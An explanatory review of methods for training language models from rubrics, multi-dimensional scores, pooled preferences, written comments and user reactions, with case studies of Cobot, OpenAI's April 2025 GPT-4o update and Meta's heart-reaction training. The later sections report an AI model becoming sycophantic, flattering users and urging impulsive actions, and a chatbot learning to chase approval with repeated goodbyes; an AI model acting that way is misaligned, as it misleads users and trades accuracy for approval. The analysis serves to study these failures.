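Rubrics are now common enough to have their own survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). It describes developers using them for tasks where no program can check the answer, and in mathematics, where rubrics can penalise a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning. In one study it cites, combining rubrics with automatic checks worked better than using either alone.

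### Where the scores become one number again

Most of these methods add the scores together before updating the learner. Many use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm in which the learner writes a group of answers to the same prompt. To get each answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average from the answer's total score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the totals vary.

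Suppose the learner writes two letters, and a judge gives each letter a point if it is accurate and another if it is gentle. If the first letter earns neither point and the second earns only the accuracy point, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second letter earns both points, the totals are 0 and 2. But the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages are still −1 and +1, and the learner gets no extra credit for being gentle.

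*GDPO* (2026) fixes this by normalising the scores separately before adding them. The second letter then gets +1 for passing one check and +2 for passing both, and a final rescaling across many prompts keeps that difference. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves in general that if the algorithm adds the scores first, answers with the same total get the same advantage, even if their individual scores differ.

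Adding the scores before normalising them can also defeat the developer's weights. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that the score that varies most can dominate the total, even when the weights are meant to give other scores real influence. If accuracy is 0 or 1 and gentleness runs from 0 to 10, equal weights make gentleness the main influence. Normalising each score separately corrects this, but it can exaggerate trivial differences. If the gentleness scores in a group are all 6.0 or 6.1, that tenth of a point can matter as much as passing or failing the accuracy check.

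Researchers were still adopting GDPO in September 2026, when *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) used it. But GDPO's last step is also a sum. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, warns that a run scoring 8 on its goal but breaking a safety rule could get a higher advantage than a safe run scoring 5. Weighted sums and strict priorities have long had this difficulty.

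### When teachers disagree

The scores discussed so far rate one answer from one point of view. In practice, developers pool judgements from many people, who may want different things.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant that helps students apply to US colleges. Its developer asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Most users come from richer families and prefer other information. The table adds invented values to this example.

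| Group | Share of users | Value of information about the grant | Value of other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Lower income | 20% | 10 | 1 |
| Average | | 2 | 1 |

The information about the grant does twice as much good on average. But 80% of comparisons favor the other information, so a reward model fitted to them scores that information 1.39 points higher (σ(1.39) ≈ 0.8). A policy trained on that reward model learns to leave out the grant. The reward model can't learn that a minority badly needed the grant information, because the data doesn't record who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information "hidden context".

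Given enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning provably ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. As in an election, this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants answer A to win could vote against its closest rival, B, even when comparing B with an answer the rater likes less.

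Averaging ratings instead of counting votes would favour the grant in this example. But it would also give more influence to anyone who uses extreme numbers, and in the robot-arm experiment people used the same scale very differently. Comparisons avoid that problem, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, even an unlimited number of them.

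Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. An answer everyone finds mediocre gets a narrow range, while one that some people love and others dislike gets a wide range. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, without labeling which were which. For one version of the method, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on only the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data and 53% with both. The drop correctly indicated that the combined data left out important information, namely which criterion each comparison used.

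The researchers then used prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. The best version of the new method did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked answers by their average score, but only 13.4% of the time when it ranked them by the bottom of their range of scores. That version judged helpfulness with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The researchers didn't train an assistant with any of these reward models.

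Ranking by the bottom of the range suits cases where a bad answer could do serious harm. It wouldn't help with the grant, because information about the grant is worth 0 to most users and would still rank below something worth 1 to everyone. The wide range does show the developer that users disagree. The developer then has to find out why, and could have the assistant ask about income.

Another option is to keep the differences. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the separate ratings in HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer, to set different targets for different people, so that one user can get brief answers and another detailed ones. Cobot, the online chat agent, went further by keeping a separate value function for each user.

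### Who writes the list

The teachers in these experiments rarely choose which dimensions they judge. Wu and colleagues chose three types of fault for their workers to mark. The HelpSteer researchers chose their qualities partly because earlier models had given inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or wordy answers, and they say the list is not exhaustive. Language models wrote most of the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written by a model can work about as well as rubrics written by people, but only when the model has a good reference answer.

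It is also unclear whether people can judge the qualities separately. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues hired about 1,000 raters and had at least three rate each answer. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Quality | Agreement between raters | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 |
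| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Raters agreed well on correctness, but their correctness ratings were almost the same as their helpfulness ratings, which may explain why the extra qualities didn't improve the reward model. They agreed much less on coherence, partly because nearly all the answers were coherent. Wu and colleagues' workers seldom marked exactly the same words as faulty, but they agreed fairly well on which sentences contained errors, and better than they agreed on which of two answers was best.

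The agreement in HelpSteer2 also came partly from which ratings the researchers kept. They dropped about 10% of the samples because raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, and in all they and their contractor excluded about half of the individual ratings. They acknowledge that some of these differences could reflect personal preference. Removing them gives a cleaner signal, but it could also remove evidence that raters wanted different things.

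Any list of qualities to rate leaves something out. In the first HelpSteer dataset, the four specific qualities accounted for 73% of the variation in helpfulness. Some of the remaining 27% probably comes from inconsistent rating, and some must come from qualities that raters weren't asked about. Metz and colleagues give the example of a household robot that arrives with general training but still has to learn where its new owners keep things, which its manufacturer could not have included in a rubric.

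A rubric for the neighbour's letter might require the right forms, the right deadlines and an expression of sympathy. A rater following it would have to give full marks to a letter that got the forms and deadlines right, opened with "Sorry for your loss" and then continued as bluntly as before.

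## Experiments that teach with sentences instead of scores

The woman who asked for the letter could say in one sentence why a single line of sympathy isn't enough, even if nobody had listed that fault. But training changes numerical settings inside the learner, so researchers need a way to turn her sentence into such a change. An early method converted comments into scores for whatever they mentioned. Newer methods use language models, which can work out much of what a comment means before being trained on it.

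### Comments about shapes and colours

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, had 104 pairs of Mechanical Turk workers play a game. One player steered a robot for eight seconds per round, collecting objects worth between −10 and 10 points, but couldn't see their values. The other player could see the values and, after each round, could send any chat messages they liked. An object's colour determined whether it added or subtracted points and its shape determined how many, but which colours and shapes had which values differed between pairs.

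The teachers judged what the robot had just done ("Keep it up excellent") in 63% of rounds and described what was valuable ("The light-blue squares are high valued") in 34%. They pointed out a better choice ("Top left would have been better") in only 6%. They tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the scores improved.

The researchers then built a learner that handles all of these comments.

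1. A standard program rates the sentiment of each comment, meaning how positive or negative it is, and the researchers stretch its ratings to a scale from −30 to 30.
2. A classifier decides whether the comment judges, describes or points out a better choice.
3. The algorithm works out which objects the comment is about. Praise and blame refer to the objects the robot has just collected, "top left" refers to the objects in that corner, and a description refers to the colours and shapes it names.
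4. The algorithm adjusts its estimates of what those objects are worth until they roughly explain the sentiment.

Step 4 fits the equation sentiment ≈ f · w, where w lists the estimated values of the nine kinds of object and f gives the share of the comment that concerns each kind. The comment about light-blue squares has a sentiment of 13 and concerns one kind of object, so the estimate for blue squares rises from 0 to about 12.7. If the robot collects two pink squares and a pink triangle and the teacher types "good job", the estimates for both kinds rise, and the squares get twice as much credit as the triangle, whichever the teacher liked. A teacher who describes the objects instead avoids this problem and can also tell the learner about ones the robot has never touched.

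Sumers and colleagues tested three artificial learners with 148 new teachers. The literal learner followed the procedure above. The pragmatic learner used the same procedure but also assumed that a bare mention such as "pink circles" is a recommendation, and that anything the teacher leaves out probably isn't worth collecting. The third learner was a small neural network trained on the first experiment's conversations to predict the values directly.

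| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human, in the first experiment | 44.3% |

The pragmatic learner came close to human performance, though the human learners had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. Sumers and colleagues also tested the learners on one kind of comment at a time. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2% from descriptions alone and 50.4% from praise and blame alone, while the literal learner scored 40.6% and 38.7%. Descriptions therefore taught more than praise and blame did, but most of that benefit depended on the learner having sensible assumptions about conversation.

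The researchers had also told the learners in advance which features mattered and which words referred to them. They could do this for three colours and three shapes, but nobody could write such a list for everything a person might say about a letter.

### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

A language model doesn't need the list. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep each comment as it is and train the model to connect it with the answer that received it.

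1. The model answers many questions, and a commentator writes a comment on each answer.
2. The researchers put the comment in front of the question and train the model to produce that answer. Bad answers stay in the training data, next to their bad comments.
3. The model then answers new questions with a favourable comment in front of each. The commentator comments on these answers too, and the researchers train the model on the comments the answers actually received.
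4. When somebody uses the finished model, the prompt again starts with a favourable comment, and the model writes the sort of answer that would earn it.

In theory, this gives

P(answer | question, comment) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer)

Suppose the model writes a blunt letter 80% of the time and a gentle one 20% of the time. The woman would call about 70% of the gentle letters and 5% of the blunt ones "clear and kind". Gentle letters that earn this comment would then make up 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 of all letters, and blunt ones 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If the prompt starts with "clear and kind", the model should therefore write a gentle letter 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.04), or 78%, of the time.

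Luo and colleagues tested the method mainly on mathematics, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the comments and supplied numerical scores for a comparison with GRPO. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 27.0% to 38.7% with comments and to 38.4% with scores.

Comments therefore worked about as well as scores here. Outperforming scores is hard in mathematics, because the most important fact about an answer is whether it is right, and a single number can convey that. The researchers also used scores within the new method, to decide which comments counted as favourable and, in the first stage, to choose one right and one wrong answer to each problem.

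The model learned what the comments meant. On one test, it got 68.5% of problems right when the prompt began with a fully positive comment and 17.1% when the comment described an incoherent answer. When the comment mentioned "superfluous code", 74.3% of the answers contained code. Average accuracy was 35.3% with comments in the style of a professional reviewer and 32.8% with comments in the style of ordinary users.

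When asked for answers that would earn praise for brevity, the model wrote shorter ones, the commentator approved, and further training shortened them again. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length to keep training stable. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, ranks training methods by how much of a comment they preserve. It places this approach at the top but warns that such models may learn to follow comments even when the comments are wrong.

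### Learning to do without the comment

Most people want a good first answer, without having to criticise a draft. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations in which a model answered, received a comment and answered again. The model learned to use the comments, so its second answers improved, but its first answers barely changed. To improve the first answers, the researchers used self-distillation, in which the model learns from the answers it wrote after reading a comment.

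1. The model answers a question, and a judge writes a comment.
2. The model revises its answer with the comment in view.
3. A reward function scores both answers.
4. The algorithm trains the model to give the good revisions in reply to the original question, with the comment removed.

In the last step, the advantage of a revision is its score minus the average score of the first answers. Suppose two of eight first answers are right and all eight revisions are right. Each revision then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. GRPO would normally subtract the average score of the revisions, which would make every advantage zero even though six answers had been corrected using the comments. This would happen often with good comments. If each revision has a 95% chance of being right, all eight are right 66% of the time.

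A second method also trains the model to predict the judge's comment on its answer. The model can then learn in detail even from a failed answer, and it can criticise its own drafts later, when no judge is available. Song and colleagues report that each method beat ordinary GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. But training a model only to predict comments can make it perform worse. When Luo and colleagues trained their model only to write GPT-5-nano's brief comments, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%.

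*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses comments in a similar way to train a product recommendation system. A simulated user reviews each recommendation, and the system uses the review to make a new one. The training algorithm then scores the old and new recommendations together. This training made the system's recommendations more accurate on three sets of Amazon reviews, where the finished system worked without the simulated user.

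In these two studies, written feedback suggests a better answer, and a numerical score determines whether the learner should adopt it. This gives some protection against bad advice, because a revision based on a mistaken comment should score poorly. But someone has to supply a reliable score, which is easy for a puzzle but much harder when judging whether a letter is tactful.

### Follow-up messages as a training signal

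Users of chat assistants often comment on answers without being asked. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model directly on these follow-up messages, without separate scores or revised answers. A model can often correct itself after a complaint, so they train it to answer as if it had known about the complaint beforehand.

1. The algorithm takes a conversation so far, the assistant's answer and the user's next message.
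2. It calculates the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. It adds the user's message to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message to use as a guide, and calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. It makes tokens more likely if their probability went up and less likely if it went down.

The change in step 3 serves as an advantage for each token:

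advantage = log π(token | history, follow-up) − log π(token | history)

Here the history includes the part of the answer that comes before the token.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or a NO. The assistant says yes but adds that water is wet, and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, but gives it 0.02 when the complaint is in the prompt. The comma's advantage is log 0.02 − log 0.6 = −3.4. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.7 to 0.75, its advantage is +0.07. Training then discourages the extra words and leaves the answer almost unchanged.

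Wu and colleagues paid people to mark the faulty words in an answer, but here the algorithm uses the complaint to find them. The researchers also looked at cases where the next message was unrelated to the answer, such as a user asking what 27 × 4 is after receiving a draft email. In these cases, the two sets of probabilities were nearly the same, so training on the message would hardly change the model.

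Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, which included about 50,000 answers that were followed by another message. The conversations came from a collection that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. The table gives each model's scores before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to compare answers and corrects for length. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and ArenaHard includes creative writing and hard questions in mathematics and coding.

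| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark, but many of the other gains are small enough to be noise. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, improved most on AlpacaEval, by 8.2 points, but got worse at hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model can reliably interpret follow-up messages. This would explain the loss on hard prompts, but it doesn't fit well with the gain on AlpacaEval.

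Two further tests make the result more convincing. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in these conversations, so the models might simply have learned to imitate them. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. They also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations. Its AlpacaEval score still rose to 50.7, but its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

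The same method can adapt a model to one person. In one experiment, a language model played a user who liked concise, casual answers that a beginner could follow. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 interactions, more than 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the trained model soon adapted. Another model learned three compatible preferences one after the other without forgetting the earlier ones.

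These results probably overstate how well the method works. The simulated users commented only on the preferences in their profiles and never changed the subject. In each test, the same language model played both the user and the judge, and its instructions as judge were to ignore factual accuracy. A model that became friendlier but less accurate could therefore have scored as well as one that became friendlier and stayed accurate.

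### Complaints from real conversations

Real users are harder to learn from. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* describes an experiment in which a model stronger than the original assistant answered the same requests again. The stronger model received either the request alone or the request along with the first answer and the user's complaint. A reward model then compared the new answers with the original ones, with or without the complaint as input.

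| What the stronger model saw | Wins when the judge saw the complaint | Wins when the judge saw only the request |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | 81% | 86% |
| The request, the first answer and the complaint | 89% | 61% |

Rewriting an answer to address a user's complaint helped satisfy that user, but it made the answer look considerably worse to a judge who knew only the request. Complaints often add a wish that wasn't in the request, such as labels on the axes of a chart, and an answer that grants it can look odd to someone who doesn't know about it. When the researchers trained a model on such rewritten answers, the content of the complaints helped on short questions that people had designed as a test, but not on longer and more complex ones.

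Praise was no easier to use, because in one of the two collections of conversations, the requests that earned praise were of unusually low quality. Many came from users who were trying to talk the assistant into something harmful and praised it as encouragement. Kleine Buening and colleagues admit that their method can't distinguish sincere feedback from this kind either, although they suggest that adding principles to the prompt might help.

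Praise is also rare in conversation. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model classify users' messages in over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% were renewed attempts at a request, with some feedback or clarification. After the fifth turn, 83% were of this second kind. People who taught the cake-baking robot with a mouse praised far more than they criticised, so a developer can't assume that teachers will behave the same way in a chat window. A satisfied user may leave or ask the next question.

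Jin and colleagues tried two ways of learning from these conversations, both starting from Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, the model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's feedback, then learns to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, which doesn't need a complaint, a language model summarises what each user seems to like, based on their past conversations. The learner then writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using the summary, and the learner is trained on the best and the worst.

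The second method scored 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, much higher than any score in the experiments of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but it started from a different model and depends on a ready-made reward model. The score is weak evidence about the value of complaints, because the method never uses a user's complaint about the answer it is improving.

The first method gives clearer evidence. In a mathematics experiment, simulated users told the model which step of a solution seemed wrong, without correcting it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. People had already located the errors by checking the solutions step by step, so the simulated users were more reliable than most real ones.

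Jin and colleagues found that filtering out poor data was essential, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues still saw some improvement with random conversations. One possible reason is that when a user's message is useless, Jin's rewriting method still produces a new answer to learn from, while Kleine Buening's method, which uses token probabilities, barely changes the model.

### Comments that spread too far

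A learner can understand a comment and still apply it in the wrong places. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that also stops using emojis in messages to the user's friends has overgeneralised the comment. To address this, *RLVF* proposes C3PO, a method that turns one comment into a small set of training examples.

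1. GPT-4 lists the kinds of request to which the comment might apply and writes examples of each.
2. It also writes similar requests to which the comment does not apply. For a comment about answering Python questions with code only, one of these asks whether Python or Julia is more popular. A fixed set of unrelated requests completes the collection.
3. The learner answers all the requests, then revises its answers to the relevant ones to follow the comment.
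4. Training teaches the learner to prefer the revised answers for relevant requests and to keep giving its original answers to the others.

For the comment about the neighbour's letter, the relevant requests might include a note to a colleague whose mother has just died, and the similar ones a letter to the neighbour's solicitor.

The researchers tested this on 100 comments with the model Mistral-7B. The first score in the table measures how much better the model followed the comment where it applied, where 0 means no change and 1 is the best possible. The second measures how much the model's behaviour changed where the comment did not apply, so it should be close to 0.

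| How the model received the comment | Where it applied | Where it did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| In the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applied | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training to imitate revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Training to prefer revised answers to the originals | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the comment in the prompt had the strongest effect on requests where the comment applied, but it also had a large effect on other requests, even though the prompt told the model to apply the comment only where relevant. Preference training on relevant requests alone changed the model's behavior more outside the comment's scope than inside it. C3PO had a smaller effect than prompting where the comment applied, but it avoided most of the unwanted effect elsewhere. The researchers also trained the model separately on two comments and added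 the resulting changes together. Across ten such pairs, the combined model followed each comment about as well as the model trained on that comment alone.

C3PO relies on GPT-4's guess about how widely the user wanted the comment to apply, and GPT-4 also did most of the scoring. If the guess is that a request for gentleness applies to every letter, C3PO will train the model to be gentle in every letter. A developer could instead discard comments that don't suit everyone, but that would also lose what each comment could have taught the model about one person.

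Mistral-7B is an old model, and newer ones may be much better at judging where a comment applies. The later personalisation experiments can't settle this because their simulated users wanted things that applied to every answer, such as no emojis or less filler praise. Those models therefore had no opportunity to apply a comment too widely.

### How much the model already understood

In the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the model learns entirely from how the user's message changes its token probabilities. If the model can't make sense of "too blunt", those probabilities won't change in a useful way, and training will teach it nothing about tact. The user provides only one sentence, so the model has to work out everything else, including which words were blunt and what a gentler letter would say.

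Users may not need to supply much information to teach a model their preferred style. The simulated user's profile was either concise or detailed, casual or professional, and beginner or expert, which makes eight possible profiles, or three bits of information. The untrained model could already write in the required style when the researchers described it in the prompt, and training on follow-up messages roughly matched that performance. The messages mainly had to indicate which of the model's existing styles to use.

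Results from real conversations were similar. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, the stronger model won 81% of comparisons without seeing the user's complaint and 89% after seeing it. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a better model, and the complaint added a modest amount.

But sentences can also teach a learner something it could not have known. The code in the game with coloured shapes was arbitrary, yet the robot could learn from one message that light-blue squares were valuable. Similarly, the woman could explain an unfamiliar mourning custom, and a capable model could probably follow it in the next draft. Most of the experiments with language models dealt with style, format or errors in reasoning, so they provide less evidence about how well training on comments can add such new knowledge.

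Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward the user has in mind, even though nobody states it as a number. One assumption is that the model draws the conclusions from the user's message that Bayes' rule would require, which a real model may not do. If it takes "too blunt" to mean "too short", it will learn to write longer letters, and the method has no outside score that would reveal the mistake. To correct it, the woman would have to complain again and the model would have to understand her better.

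## Deployed systems that learned from their users' approval

Most of the teachers in these experiments were paid participants, study volunteers, or language models simulating users. A few systems have learned from people who came to chat with friends, ask for advice or write code, and who often reacted only when they felt like it. Nobody gave these people a goal or checked whether they were consistent.

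### Cobot and its "parents"

LambdaMOO, founded in 1990, is a text-only virtual world where users type what their characters say and do. Cobot was a program with its own character there. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty people. It was already popular for answering questions about who socialised with whom when, on 10 May 2000, its developers let it act unprompted and began training it on users' reactions. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reports on the next five months.

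Every few minutes, Cobot chose among nine actions. Four raised sports or politics as a topic, either by saying that Cobot wanted to discuss it or by quoting a sentence from the Boston Globe's pages on it. Two started a "roll call", a local game in which one person announces a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot could also comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or stay silent.

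Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. The developers also counted gestures that people already used to show approval or disapproval, such as hugging or spanking Cobot, but gave them less weight. All feedback counted towards Cobot's latest action until it took another. This caused some errors because Cobot still answered questions, so a user who rewarded a good answer could unknowingly reinforce an unrelated roll call.

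Isbell and colleagues gave Cobot a separate value function and policy for each user instead of one for the whole community. Users wanted different things, and Cobot received fewer than 700 training examples a month, too few to learn from scratch how the presence of each of about 250 people should affect its behaviour. Separate policies also limited the influence of anyone who gave far more feedback than the rest.

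When several users were in the room, Cobot chose its action from a mixture of their policies. For one user, known as M, it learned to start roll calls 99% of the time. For a user it had learned nothing about, it would choose equally among nine actions, two of which were roll calls, so it would start a roll call 22% of the time. If only these two users were in the room and their policies counted equally, Cobot would start a roll call about 61% of the time.

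Each policy could also depend on the social situation. Cobot tracked how active the user was, how often others addressed them, and how many of the people present were their usual companions. It also tracked the pace of the conversation, the room it was in, and recent roll calls and gestures such as grinning. Each of these features had a weight for every action, and a positive weight made that action more likely. One extra feature was always on, so its weights recorded what the user liked regardless of the situation.

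Cobot took 63,123 of these actions in five months and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Most of the users, 218, gave feedback 20 times or fewer. Only 15 gave feedback 50 times or more, including User M, who gave it 594 times. Isbell and colleagues call these devoted teachers Cobot's "parents".

Cobot's policies matched what its most active teachers rewarded, even though its average reward fell over the five months, which in a video game would mean it had failed to learn. User S, for example, liked comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot learned to choose these 38% of the time for S, compared with 11% by chance. When M or S entered the Living Room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards their preferences, and shifted back when they left.

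M and S nevertheless gave less feedback over time. Isbell and colleagues conclude that satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake. They also suspect that the novelty wore off, since LambdaMOO's users had often tired of features they enjoyed at first. Total feedback from M and S fell, punishments included, whereas irritated users would probably have punished Cobot more. M and S could still have lost interest in teaching for reasons unrelated to Cobot's progress.

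The change in Cobot's behaviour when M walked in is fairly strong evidence of learning, because the program was the same with and without M. It shows that Cobot did what M rewarded, but not that M enjoyed the Living Room more. For the vast majority of users, Cobot's policy stayed close to random because they gave it so little to learn from.

*Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes four users whose preferences seemed to change with the situation. Among them, User O especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several or when Cobot was repeating itself. User C had different preferences while everyone in the room was starting roll calls one after another. User P followed Cobot to its own room, where it was generally alone, and trained it there, apparently with different preferences from the ones P had in the Living Room. These teachers sent only rewards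 and punishments, so Cobot had to link their approval to the situation by itself, although the developers had chosen which features it could use. The evidence that it found the right links comes mostly from the developers' knowledge of these users.

Some residents complained that Cobot made the Living Room noisier. The developers dealt with this outside the learning algorithm by limiting how often Cobot could act, giving users a command to silence it for a while, and letting trusted regulars tell it to ignore particular people.

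### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Cobot could please User M without starting more roll calls for everybody else. ChatGPT, by contrast, had one default personality for 500 million weekly users, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges as a limitation. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

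OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

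A model can learn to flatter users even if nobody meant to reward flattery. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. In this invented example, the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer wins once w exceeds one third, so a small change in the weights can reverse what the model learns. OpenAI hasn't published the real numbers.

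It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the shift. OpenAI says user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. But the company calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI didn't report training the same update without the ratings, which would have isolated their effect. Controlled experiments on sycophancy are better suited to measuring this effect.

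OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive reactions.

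OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used to train the model. A flattering model ought to do well on such a test, so the good result confirmed that users approved of the answers but was poor evidence that the answers deserved approval.

After the full rollout, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Within two days, by Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Users' reactions seem to have helped both cause the fault and reveal it. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

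OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first account, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily and to let them choose among several default personalities. That choice would bring ChatGPT slightly closer to Cobot's separate policies.

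### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta's experiment was more informative because it varied only the weight given to users' approval in training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model for the Meta AI chatbot on "Love Reactions", the hearts that users can leave on an answer by pressing and holding it. Users leave a heart on about 0.1% of answers.

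1. The researchers collected a million answers, a tenth of which had a heart, and trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get one.
2. Two other reward models, trained on comparisons by annotators, scored helpfulness and safety.
3. The learner wrote four answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the ones that scored best. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which produced three versions of the model.
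4. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

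The 28% increase in hearts is unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, since the researchers' margin of error runs from about 1% to 19%. The researchers also treated every prompt as independent, so the true margins are probably wider if a few users left many of the hearts.

Han and colleagues claim that their models received more hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but their measurements only loosely support this. The helpfulness score fell by 4% in one version and 16% in the other, and both versions gave unsafe answers slightly more often.

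The rise in goodbyes shows how a learner can misinterpret approval. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to receive one. The user may have liked the whole conversation, but the reward model linked the heart to the last message. Replies from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions as replies from the version trained without them. The version trained with the higher weight on hearts sometimes repeated goodbyes turn after turn when a user typed gibberish.

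Otherwise, training on the hearts mainly made the model more cheerful. It used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. A model trained this way might have written the neighbour a warmer letter, but there is no reason to expect that the deadlines in it would be more reliable.

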